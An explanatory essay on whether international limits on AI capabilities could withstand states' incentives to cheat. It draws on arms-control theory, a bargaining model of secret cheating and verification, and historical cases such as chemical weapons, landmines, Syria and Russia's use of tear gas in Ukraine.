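# Which limits on AI capabilities would survive states' incentive to cheat

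## The claim that only bans on weak weapons last

Arms control is agreement between states, often hostile ones, to restrict their own weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, by the American defence analysts Scharre and Lamberth (2022), defines it broadly to include treaties, non-binding understandings and unwritten mutual restraint, covering the research, development, production, fielding or use of a weapon. In the classic statement of its purpose, quoted in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 13-9* (2022), the Cold War theorists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin said that arms control should make war less likely, less violent if it comes, and cheaper to prepare for. Governments and researchers have now proposed such limits on artificial intelligence. Some would restrict what militaries may let AI systems do, and others would restrict how far anyone may develop them.

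Two rivals that both build a new weapon often end up about where they started relative to each other, but poorer. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2020) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states could in principle negotiate the same outcome without the expense, yet very seldom do. Part of the reason is the incentive to cheat. Whatever its rival does, a state does better by breaking the agreement, because it either becomes the only one with the weapon or avoids being the only one without it. Both states face this incentive, even though both would prefer that they both comply rather than both cheat.

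### Cheating and checking

Suppose two families fish the same lake and agree to give up large nets because the fish stock is shrinking. *Defection* means breaking an agreed limit, secretly or openly, as a family would by going out at night with a large net. The family first has to make the net. *Breakout* is the moment when a cheating party has the banned capability in usable form, which here is the day the net is ready. *Breakout time* is how long it takes to reach that point.

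States watch one another with satellites, spies and intercepted signals. This is *unilateral monitoring*, checking without the other side's help. *Verification* is the wider term for any means by which one party checks that another keeps to a limit, including on-site inspection. Inspection that proves compliance may also reveal secrets a rival can exploit, just as a neighbour who searches a boathouse for banned nets also learns which door has no lock. Coe and Vaynman regard this *transparency-security trade-off* as the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that it endangers the state that submits to it.

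The twine in the boathouse could be made into a net or used to moor a boat. A technology with both civilian and military applications is *dual use*, and Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, observe that almost all technology is, to some degree. In their view, being dual use does not by itself doom an agreement. The harm comes from its effect on information, which depends mainly on two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell the military use from the civilian one. *Integration* is how deeply the technology is embedded in the civilian economy and in other military work. If the family uses twine throughout the household, an inspector who counts it will also see much of their private life.

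Agreements also differ in what they restrict. Some forbid a state to have a capability, as the landmine ban does. Some cap the amount, as New START did for American and Russian nuclear warheads until it expired in February 2026. Others restrict only its use in war. A state that has promised not to possess something must build it before it can benefit from cheating, which takes time and may leave traces. If it has promised only not to use something it already owns, it can cheat almost immediately.

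Secret cheating and open withdrawal also call for different defences. Inspectors can catch secret cheating, but they don't help against withdrawal, which the departing state announces. The other states are protected only if they have time to catch up before the departing state benefits from leaving. The same treaty can face both problems. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, recalls that Russian violations of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles led the first Trump administration to withdraw from it.

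### The low-value criterion

Many people who study this history conclude that a limit on a military capability lasts only if the capability has little military value. This is the *low-value criterion*, where *military value* means what a state believes the capability adds to its power in war or in bargaining. The idea goes back at least to M. W. Royse's 1928 book on aerial bombardment, which Crootof (2015) quotes. Royse noticed that the Hague peace conferences had condemned expanding bullets and bombing from balloons but had left high-explosive shells, mines and torpedoes alone. Royse concluded that states restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness".

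The usual modern example compares nuclear weapons with chemical weapons. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre write that nuclear weapons cause far more suffering, yet most states have renounced chemical weapons instead. They attribute the difference to military value.

The most developed version of this claim is in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts 2015). Watts, a law professor and army reserve lawyer, reviewed the record from poison to nuclear weapons to find which properties of a weapon make states accept rules about it. He found six: effectiveness, novelty, the extent of deployment, whether field hospitals can treat the wounds, disruptiveness and public notoriety. He writes that effectiveness "may be" the most important, and he distinguishes two kinds. A weapon can reach enemies that an attacker could not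 otherwise reach, as incendiaries do against dug-in troops, or it can win wars outright. Weapons that are effective in either way have mostly escaped prohibition, and so have disruptive ones. Popes banned the crossbow, at least against Christians, in 1097 and again in 1139, probably because it let a peasant with little training kill a knight, but it was in common use by the end of the twelfth century.

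Crootof lists eight traits that seem to help a ban succeed:

- the weapon causes unnecessary suffering;
- it is inherently indiscriminate;
- it is ineffective;
- other means can do the same military job;
- the prohibition is clear and narrow;
- earlier rules already cover the weapon or something like it;
- the public and campaigning groups care about it;
- enough states, including those that make or use the weapon, commit themselves.

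According to Crootof, most failed bans were on weapons that were both extremely effective and, at the time, unique in what they could do. Scharre and Lamberth read her and Watts as agreeing that effectiveness is arguably the most important factor. That is a fair reading of Watts, though he says only that it "may be". Crootof expressly declines to weigh her eight factors against each other, and she singles out state commitment as the best indicator of success. That indicator is less useful than it sounds, because whether a limit will last is largely a question of whether states will stay committed to it.

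Watts and Crootof also disagree about chemical weapons, a central case. Watts holds that they never offered enough advantage to count as effective. Crootof thinks they have proved useful in many situations, and she cites the ban's success as evidence that the law does not always give way to effective weapons. Whether the ban supports the criterion therefore depends on how valuable the weapons were. If analysts judge a weapon's value by whether states later gave it up, no case can contradict the criterion. A fair test measures that value by what governments believed about the weapon when they signed and what they were willing to sacrifice to keep it.

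In *House of Cards* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray reached an equally bleak conclusion through a different argument, his "arms control paradox". States need arms control when they are hostile to each other, but the more they want to fight, the less interest they have in limiting their arms. Once relations improve, agreement comes easily but no longer matters much. Gray's conclusion is that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant". Trachtenberg restates the point with the example that the United States neither has nor needs arms treaties with Britain or France. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) repeated the argument this August.

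Gray looks at how hostile the parties are, while Watts looks at the weapon, though people often group Gray's claim under the low-value criterion. The two claims can lead to different predictions, since two bitter enemies might both regard some weapon as useless, and two wary but stable rivals might both fear a very useful one. Scharre and Lamberth also count several successful treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union despite their mutual hostility, which is hard to reconcile with Gray's "impossible". A defender of Gray can answer that those treaties followed from political conditions and never changed them. According to Payne (2020), in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*, Gray's main target was the hope that talks about weapons would turn enemies into partners. Even if that hope is false, a particular limit can still hold for twenty years. Politics may also affect agreements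 less uniformly than Gray allowed. Jane Vaynman's 2026 book, the subject of New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, traces some agreements between adversaries to periods of domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leader.

### Value is one term among several

Scharre and Lamberth treat military value as central but also consider other factors. They ask first whether states want a limit (desirability) and then whether states could sustain it (feasibility).

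Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness, a loose term that covers cruel injuries, indiscriminate effects and the danger of upsetting a political or strategic order. A state wants to keep the weapon and also wants its enemies not to have it, and its choice depends on which wish is stronger. The ban on permanently blinding lasers shows that this balance can favour restraint. People found the injury vile, and armies could still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily.

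Feasibility has four parts. The first is clarity. Soldiers on both sides can recognize "no gas" as a line, but not "gas only in some circumstances". The second is the ability to comply. Early in the twentieth century, the law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking the ship, which left the submarine exposed to any armed merchant ship. Germany tried to follow the rule in the First World War and gave up. Accidents can also break a limit that states are trying to keep. Britain and Germany both held back from bombing each other's cities until August 1940, when German crews strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the Blitz followed. The third part is the ability to verify compliance, through inspectors or a state's own intelligence. The fourth is the number of states that must cooperate. The Cold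 War was an easy case because only two had to.

They concede that most successful bans cover weapons of modest use, but call it "oversimplified" to conclude that no weapon with military value can be successfully banned. They give the example of gas. The mere threat of it forces an enemy to fight in masks, which restrict sight and breathing and spoil aim, so they argue that far more armies would use gas if military value alone decided the matter. Watts also cautions that rules on a weapon's use may hold even where an outright ban would not. For example, armies may use incendiaries against military targets but have accepted limits on using them where civilians are concentrated.

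Scharre and Lamberth argue that states hold back mainly because they fear the other side will answer in kind. They cite James Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always brought violations by the other. A weapon that is immensely valuable to the only state that has it may be worth little once a rival has it too. The temptation to cheat therefore depends on how big a lead the state would gain and how long that lead would last, and a quick response by the rival can reduce that temptation.

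Japan's history with firearms supports the idea that a weapon's value to a state depends on the rivals that state faces. After 1603 the Tokugawa shogunate, having ended the country's feudal wars, gathered the gunsmiths in one city, paid them salaries and let production dwindle. It neglected firearms for some 250 years. Guns were no less effective than before, but the rulers had little need of them until an American naval squadron sailed into Tokyo Bay in 1853. Within a few decades Japan had a modern military.

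### Why AI is a hard case

AI fits badly into a scheme devised for bullets and ships, partly because it is a general-purpose technology. Scharre and Lamberth compare a ban on military AI to a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization", because nobody could have said whether such a pledge covered a civilian railway that might carry troops. States of that period did agree on rules for particular products of industry, such as submarines and gas shells, and for the same reason the serious AI proposals single out particular uses. Even so, civilian and military uses are highly integrated, since the software that recognises objects in a factory can also recognise tanks.

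AI is also mostly software, which makes limits on it hard to verify. A bomb that picks its own target can look exactly like one that cannot. Even if inspectors read the code, the state could install a different version after they leave, far faster than it could build a missile factory. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with nuclear inspection, in which a neutron detector could distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. They find no AI counterpart that experts would accept as conclusive. States could partly get around the problem by restricting something visible instead, such as all small armed drones regardless of programming, or by monitoring the specialised chips used to train large models, which are physical objects made in only a few factories.

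The military value of AI is also still uncertain, which can make limits easier or harder to agree. Giving up a weapon is easier before an army relies on it, and governments banned blinding lasers before anyone had fielded them. But governments may also refuse to give up something that could turn out to be decisive. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied his own criteria to such weapons and expected no meaningful treaty soon, with uncertainty about their effectiveness a chief reason. Diplomats cannot wait for this uncertainty to be resolved. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) observe in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design rules.

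### Five limits, four questions

Five proposals give the low-value criterion a fair trial, because they differ so much in what they would cost a state that obeyed them:

- keeping AI out of the decision to use nuclear weapons;
- human control of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human command;
- limits on cyber attacks that AI systems carry out on their own;
- limits on biological design tools, AI models that help to design proteins, viruses or other biological material;
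- a *training cap*, an agreed ceiling on how large a training run, or how capable a model, may be. The usual measure of size is *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model.

The first three mostly restrict use. The last two reach back to what a state or a company may build in the first place.

Four questions apply to each limit. What would a state gain by cheating, given that its rival may soon do the same? How long would breakout take? How likely are others to detect the cheating before breakout, through inspection or unilateral monitoring? And what secrets would inspection expose?

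The low-value criterion is based only on the first question, and holds that a limit can last where the gain from cheating is small. A limit on a valuable capability can last only if the other three answers compensate for the larger gain, with a breakout slow and visible enough for rivals to respond before the cheater can benefit. A better answer to one of the last two questions can also mean a worse answer to the other, because the surest way to raise the chance of detection is to let inspectors see more.

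## When secret cheating pays: a bargaining model

States often refuse to disarm because they fear the other side will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this explanation incomplete, because the other side could calm the fear by letting inspectors in. They built a mathematical model to work out why states so often refuse to do so.

### How the game works

State B could build a new weapon, and state A wants to stop it. The two are also bargaining over disputed matters such as territory, worth a total of 1 each period. In every period, A either offers B a division of those stakes or takes a costly action against B. The action stands for anything A might do alone to protect its position, such as sanctions, air strikes, invasion or an arms build-up. If B accepts the offer, it then decides whether to try to build the weapon.

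Each attempt costs money and may fail, in which case B can try again in the next period. If an attempt succeeds, B reveals it at once, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining. A failed attempt stays secret unless A's monitoring detects it.

Without a deal, B tries to arm, and A either tolerates this or responds with war or an arms race. B also keeps inspectors out because they might learn things that would help A in a war. It doesn't need to hide its arming, since A expects that anyway. A deal can spare both states these outcomes. B gives up arming, and A offers it better terms in return. If A catches B cheating, both go back to behaving as they would without a deal.

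Six quantities decide whether such a deal can hold without inspections:

- λ (lambda) is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period. A high λ means a short breakout time: at λ = 0.1 breakout takes ten periods on average, and at λ = 0.3 just over three.
- τ (tau) is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- k is the cost of one period's attempt.
- δ (delta) is the weight B puts on the future. At δ = 0.9, a benefit in the next period is worth 90 per cent of the same benefit now.
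- S is the surplus, the value that a deal saves by avoiding the costs of arming and conflict.
- G is B's gain from being newly armed rather than punished. Coe and Vaynman write it as W − V, where W is what B can expect once armed and V is what it gets under punishment.

If B cheats, it pays k, and one of three things follows. The attempt may succeed, with probability λ. It may fail and be caught, with probability τ(1 − λ). Or it may fail unnoticed, and the deal carries on as if nothing had happened. B therefore loses the benefits of the deal with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). Those benefits can be worth at most S to B, because if A gave away more than that, A would do better without the deal. A deal without inspections is possible when

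δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating. The right side is what it can expect to gain, which Coe and Vaynman call the temptation to cheat.

### A worked example

Suppose that δ = 0.9, S = 2 and k = 0.1. These invented numbers only illustrate how the formula behaves. At this δ the disputed stakes are worth 10 over the whole future, so a deal saves a fifth of that amount.

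With G = 5 and λ = 0.1, the temptation is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.35. The left side is 0.18 + 1.62τ, so τ must be at least 0.17 ÷ 1.62, or about 0.10. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Gain from arming (G) | Chance of success per period (λ) | Temptation to cheat | Detection needed (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.01 | none |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.08 | none |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.35 | about 0.10 |
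| 5 | 0.3 | 1.25 | about 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.15 | even 1 is too low |

At G = 1, B would spend 0.1 on arming for an expected return of 0.09, so it would not arm even without a deal. Coe and Vaynman set such cases aside because the states have nothing to negotiate. At G = 2, B would gain from arming if there were no deal. But a deal still needs no detection, because a successful attempt to arm reveals itself, and B then loses the benefits of the deal.

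The rows with G = 5 describe equally valuable weapons that need very different monitoring. When the chance of success per period rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the required chance of detection rises from about 10 to 56 per cent. At a 0.5 chance of success, even certain detection does not deter B, because B can lose at most δS, or 1.8, and gets one attempt with an even chance of success before A can react.

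Coe and Vaynman rule out that last case by assuming short periods, so that λ and k are small and A can respond before B has armed much. This assumption fits battleships, which took years to build, better than it fits software.

The surplus, S, matters as much as the gain, G. If S were 4 instead of 2, the 56 per cent requirement would fall to about 7 per cent. A valuable weapon may therefore be easier to limit than we would expect from G alone, if competing over it would be ruinously expensive. The example varies one quantity at a time, but in the full model S depends partly on the others.

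### What inspectors may see

Coe and Vaynman call the minimum τ in the table the *transparency requirement*. According to their Corollary 1, states will make a deal without inspections if and only if unilateral monitoring meets this minimum. They expect warships to be easier to limit in this way than cyber weapons with a similar impact, because warships are large and look different from civilian ships.

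If satellites and spies don't detect enough, B can raise τ by admitting inspectors. But the inspectors may also discover where B is weak, and A might then prefer to attack or build up its own forces rather than keep the deal. B can also expel the inspectors and then arm, which alerts A at once but denies it the chance to strike while B is exposed. A deal has to be worth more to each side than these alternatives, which limits how much B can safely reveal. This ceiling is the *security requirement*. By Corollary 3, when unilateral monitoring is too weak, a deal is possible only if the minimum lies below the ceiling. Suppose that a treaty needs a 56 per cent chance of detection. The states can then agree if B can safely allow inspections that detect 70 per cent of attempts, but not if its limit is 40 per cent.

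Corollary 2 covers the case in which inspectors learn whether B is arming but nothing else that A could exploit. A deal is then always possible, however great the temptation to cheat, even if detection is uncertain. Coe and Vaynman consider a case in which B could quickly acquire a decisive weapon and A could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, A would know at once that B had started and would respond at the same speed as it would have without a treaty. The treaty would therefore leave A no worse off militarily, and both sides would save money for as long as it held.

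This result contradicts the low-value criterion, under which a large gain from cheating is enough on its own to make a limit fail. The result depends on λ being small, as the last row of the table shows. Even so, the model may explain why the criterion so often looks right. A more valuable weapon requires more transparency and therefore more intrusive inspection, which is more likely to exceed what the inspected state can safely allow.

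How quickly inspection becomes dangerous depends partly on the limit. A ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs requires visits to a few large plants that work slowly, whereas a ban on turning freely available material into bombs would require visits to many military bases, where the work could pass for tests of ordinary explosives. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran followed this logic. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. How quickly the danger grows also depends on the state. Inspectors learn little new in a country with a free press and civilian-owned plants, but a great deal in one where the army runs the factories and helps to keep the government in power.

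Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the starkest case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off. That is hard to know, because the United States was already trying to overthrow Saddam, but there is strong evidence that he feared the inspectors for his own safety.

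A neutral inspectorate could in principle report only whether a state had complied, but both sides would have to trust it, and Iraq's experience shows why they might not. Better sensors would also help, because they raise τ without requiring a state to admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman suspect that spy satellites and electronic eavesdropping help to explain why most arms agreements date from the later twentieth century.

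### Why a cap can need less checking than a ban

A few hidden warheads would transform the balance of power against a rival with none but barely change it against a rival with a hundred. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a limit of zero, at least for a state skilled enough to build them quickly.

If cheating is worth G = 5 under a ban and G = 2 under a cap, with λ = 0.3, the ban needs a 56 per cent chance of detection to deter cheating and the cap needs none. A cap also saves less money, so S would probably be smaller. If S fell from 2 to 1, the cap would need about 27 per cent, roughly half what the ban needs. The formula leaves out one practical advantage of a ban, which is that finding a single warhead proves a violation, whereas an inspector checking a cap has to count them all.

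### Telling military from civilian use

Vaynman and Volpe asked what makes the trade-off mild or severe for a given technology. Distinguishability affects how much monitoring a treaty needs, and integration affects how much harm inspection does. They judge distinguishability by the technology's physical features, whether military and civilian versions follow the same path of development, how armies deploy it, and how quickly a civilian version can be converted.

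They tested this on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms, and rated each one high or low on both properties. Some changed category over time, which produced 29 episodes. They then used case studies to see what agreements states had reached and whether problems of detection or disclosure had hindered agreement.

| | Few uses | Widely integrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles after 1970. The technology itself put few obstacles in the way of agreement. | 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft. States often agreed, but relied on their own intelligence or restricted the inspections. |
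| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. States sometimes accepted intrusive inspections. | 5 episodes, including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology. Almost no agreements emerged. |

They call the bottom right-hand cell the "dead zone". The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed. Military value alone doesn't explain the failure, since both governments saw the danger of a race and the benefits of a limit. The difficulty was that a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused, but could find no acceptable way to prove that the shuttle was harmless.

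The findings fit the theory well, but the researchers who proposed the theory also did the rating, and only two episodes fall in the most favourable cell. They also count the one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, as support because it lacks working verification. The prediction is hard to refute if it can be confirmed both when a treaty exists and when none does.

They expect controls on military AI to fail for the same reasons as controls on other technologies in the dead zone. They suggest that states limit behaviour rather than capabilities, although others could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. Their prediction about AI is an extrapolation, because their data leave out technologies, such as electricity, that only improve weapons, and much military AI is of that kind.

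States can also make cheating easier to spot by restricting the civilian version of a technology. Coe and Vaynman point out that the powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, which would have made it much harder to mechanise an army in secret, but at a huge cost to their economies. Their model doesn't cover such bargains, which would include a training cap that bound civilian developers as well as armies. Any civilian progress that the cap prevented would count against it.

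### After detection

Detection deters a state only if something bad follows. Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the American research institute RAND, that a state may accept the risk of being caught if it expects to come out ahead anyway. He developed the point in a January 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts (2001) summarises at length in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

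Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget. He thought economic and political sanctions would restrain a cautious violator more than a bold one, and that the injured state might drop them to protect policies it cared about more. *Restorative* military measures return both sides to where they would have been without the treaty. He doubted these would deter much, since a cheater could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". *Punitive* military measures leave the cheater worse off than before. They require the injured state to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race, and a rival may doubt that it will do either.

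The main punishment in Coe and Vaynman's model is restorative, meaning that the two states go back to having no deal. It works there because B loses something valuable that the deal provided. Iklé's cheater is "even" only compared with before the treaty. His pessimism therefore fits treaties that give a state little beyond its rival's restraint, but it fits less well when a treaty also brings trade, aid or access to technology.

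Roberts found the problem harder in treaties with many members, because a violation may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's breach of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq. Allies had also come to distrust American evidence of violations, and he suspected some found it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to act on it. Permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the United States and China, can veto collective punishment of themselves or their friends.

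### Where the model is weakest

Only B can arm in the basic game, whereas the United States and China could both break a limit on AI. Coe and Vaynman extend the game to two states that can both arm in their online appendix, and find that the main results hold. But the one surplus must now outweigh both states' temptation to cheat. If both sides have G = 5 and λ = 0.1, and S is still 2, the chance of detecting each side's arming must rise from about 10 per cent to about 32 per cent. At λ = 0.3 no amount of monitoring is enough.

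The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest number would make little difference, but frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that expects to be punished anyway has less reason to comply. Technologies that are hard to distinguish are the most likely to cause false alarms.

The model also assumes that both players know all the payoffs. That assumption fails for Iraq, since Washington largely failed to see how much Saddam feared inspection. It may also fail for AI, whose military value is still uncertain. But uncertainty can sometimes help. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that a state that is almost sure its rival would cheat will not negotiate at all. If political upheaval in the rival's capital makes the state less sure, a deal becomes worth the risk, but only with close monitoring. Friendly states respond to the same kind of doubt by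 replacing informal restraint with written agreements that require only light reporting.

Finally, each state in the model is a single actor. In the 1980s, however, Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military secrets. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic disputes over arms control are bitter only because the trade-off is usually severe, so no acceptable inspection would satisfy the hawks. Their reply doesn't address private companies, which build most of the leading AI systems and could break a limit without their government's knowledge.

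## Bans on weapons of doubtful use: gas, germ weapons and landmines

The low-value criterion leaves open whether a limit will last just because what it restricts has little military value. Gas, germ weapons and landmines help answer that question, because many of the governments that renounced them thought they were giving up very little.

### Forty-four attempts

Scharre and Lamberth end their paper with a list of 44 attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. They call an attempt successful if it limited which weapons states developed, how many they built, where they deployed them or whether they used them. They do not require perfect compliance, because hardly any agreement has achieved it. Their verdicts fall into four groups.

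| Verdict | Attempts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, at least in part | 29 | expanding bullets, weapons on the moon, nuclear tests, blinding lasers |
| Successful during the Cold War, then collapsed | 2 | missile defences, intermediate-range missiles |
| Failed, short-lived or collapsed | 10 | crossbows, submarines, bombing of undefended cities, gas shells (1899) |
| Unknown | 3 | poisoned, concealed and fire-tipped weapons in ancient India |

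The list has no column for military value, so readers have to judge it themselves. Eight of the ten failures concerned things that armies or navies plainly wanted, such as crossbows, submarines and battleships. The other two concerned gas shells and bombs dropped from balloons, which governments restricted in 1899 before anyone knew what they could do. Some of the successful limits required states to give up almost nothing, such as the bans on weapons on the moon and on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. Others restricted nuclear tests, the spread of nuclear weapons and the number of American and Soviet launchers, all of which mattered a great deal to the states concerned.

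Limits on weak weapons therefore seldom fail, at least on this list. But if states never wanted a weapon, a ban on it succeeds without restraining anybody.

Gas and landmines each appear on the list more than once, with opposite results, and these cases are more informative than the totals. The 1899 declaration against gas shells collapsed in the First World War, while the 1925 Geneva Protocol against the use of gas largely held on the battlefields of the Second World War. By then armies had learned how little gas achieved. The complicated rules on landmine use agreed in 1980 did not work, but Scharre and Lamberth rate the complete ban of 1997 as generally successful. The ban was simpler than the earlier rules, and the states that most wanted mines did not join it, though mines were still as useful as before.

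### Why armies stopped using gas

The first gas attacks of the First World War had little effect. French tear gas drifted away in the open air, and when Germany fired 18,000 gas shells at Russian positions in January 1915, the cold turned the gas to liquid. The chlorine attack at Ypres that April killed or injured 6,000 French troops and opened a gap in the line, which Germany failed to exploit, partly because its soldiers hesitated to walk into the cloud. Germany argued that it had not broken the 1899 declaration, which covered only projectiles, because its troops had opened canisters by hand. The armies fired 66 million gas shells during the war, and gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead.

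In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tonnes of mustard gas and made almost no use of it in battle. The military historian Bret Devereaux, in an essay in acoup.blog's *Collections* series, thinks this is because gas works badly for a modern army. Such an army survives by hiding and wins by moving faster than its enemy can react, and long-lasting gas contaminates the ground it wants to cross. Protection against gas is also cheap. Devereaux puts a gas mask at about $270 and a protective suit at around $200, compared with about $700 for a rifle, and no suit will stop a one-ton bomb. An army would also need tons of gas to do serious damage to troops spread out in the open. In 1995, members of a Japanese cult released about five litres of the nerve agent sarin in the crowded Tokyo subway, close to ideal conditions for an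 attacker, and killed 12 people.

Devereaux compares gas with whatever else an army could fire, and argues that the same weight of high explosive costs less, keeps longer and does more damage. Gas becomes more useful when two weak armies fight from fixed positions, because their soldiers often have no masks and their commanders have little better to use. Iraq turned to gas in the 1980s after its mobile offensive against Iran had failed, and the Syrian government's alternative was often a barrel packed with explosives and scrap. Devereaux also notes that Russia and the United States would not sign the bans on landmines or cluster munitions, yet both agreed to destroy their gas.

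Scharre and Lamberth accept that gas offered little military advantage, but they put more weight on fear of retaliation to explain why states refrained from using it. Japan used gas against China, which had none, and Germany murdered people with gas in the Holocaust but did not use it against powers that could retaliate with it. Devereaux doubts that fear explains much, because the combatants had already gone to every other extreme. He finds it hard to believe that Stalin would have held back a war-winning weapon when German troops were outside Moscow.

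The two explanations fit together better than Devereaux allows, because even a modest threat can deter a state from an attack that would gain it little. They are also hard to separate, because the victims who could not retaliate usually had no masks either, so gas was both safer to use against them and more effective. British planning for a German invasion offers a little evidence for each explanation. Britain meant to use gas even though Germany could have responded in kind, which suggests that fear of retaliation is a weaker deterrent when a country's survival is at stake. But it planned to use the gas on ports the Germans had captured, where unprotected dockworkers would be unloading ships, and preferred explosives for the landing beaches.

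In his 1997 book *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, Richard Price asks why gas was singled out when armies have kept many other weapons of doubtful use without anyone outlawing them. Neither explanation answers this. Price argues that the 1899 declaration had already marked gas as a weapon whose use needed a special excuse, and that governments later came to treat abstaining from it as a sign of being civilised. If he is right, gas's low military value is partly a result of the taboo, because officers who think a weapon shameful don't train with it or develop tactics for it.

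The lawyer Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, likewise credits a legal taboo. She thinks inspections and near-universal condemnation reinforced it. She also says that attempts to ban a technology usually collapse once the technology becomes central to military power. A taboo can also be selective. In her other example, many colonial powers claimed that the 1899 ban on expanding bullets applied only to wars among Europeans.

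A taboo alone did not persuade the superpowers to disarm. According to *Good News on Chemical Weapons* (Erath, 2023), the United States had no plan to use its Cold War stockpile and kept it because potential enemies had one. Price's argument applies better to the use of chemical weapons than to their possession, and it helps explain why governments that use gas nearly always deny it.

### Gas since the Chemical Weapons Convention

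The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went beyond the ban on use by forbidding members to make or keep chemical weapons. It also set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to carry out inspections. The United States destroyed the last of its stockpile on 7 July 2023. By then, states had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, as the British representative, Roper, acknowledged in *Statement to the 104th Session of the Executive Council*.

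Syria showed the limits of destroying only the weapons a state declares. According to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026), it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under American and Russian pressure and to avert air strikes. It then handed over a stockpile, but there were still sarin and chlorine attacks during its civil war, and OPCW investigators attributed several to government forces. Chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical, so inspectors could not have removed it from the country. For years, the OPCW also said it could not accept Syria's declaration as complete.

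The OPCW runs the most intrusive inspection system of any global disarmament treaty, and it had suspected for a decade that Syria was hiding something. Inspectors found a cache of undeclared weapons only in May 2026, working with the new authorities after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The cache included rockets of the type that had carried sarin into the Damascus suburb of Ghouta in 2013, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In August the OPCW confirmed that Syria had destroyed 42 aerial bombs from the find, the first such destruction there since 2014. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that in early November a team identified what may be further equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

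Russia's conduct in Ukraine is a different kind of breach, mostly involving CS, a tear gas. The convention lets police use CS on rioters but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare, a distinction that Scharre and Lamberth call perverse. The OPCW (2024) found CS in a grenade in a Ukrainian trench and in the soil beside it. After a second visit, the OPCW (2025) reported CS or its traces in every grenade collected from a set of dugouts. The organisation did not say who had used the grenades. Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* quotes its explanation that its mandate was only to establish whether the grenades were on the front line, not to trace where they came from.

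In a statement to the OPCW, Ukraine (2025) reported more than 9,905 cases of Russia using chemical agents between February 2023 and June 2025, with 2,591 soldiers seeking medical care. Fenbert (2026), in *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*, puts the Ukrainian figure at 14,000. This November the OPCW circulated to its members a 79-page report of Ukraine's own investigation into a single attack, according to Vivdych (2026) in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*. The OPCW has confirmed only that Ukraine's methods met its standards. Russia's envoy says the report relies on a fabricated social media post, and Moscow has long denied using chemicals in the war. More than thirty governments have nonetheless called on Russia to stop.

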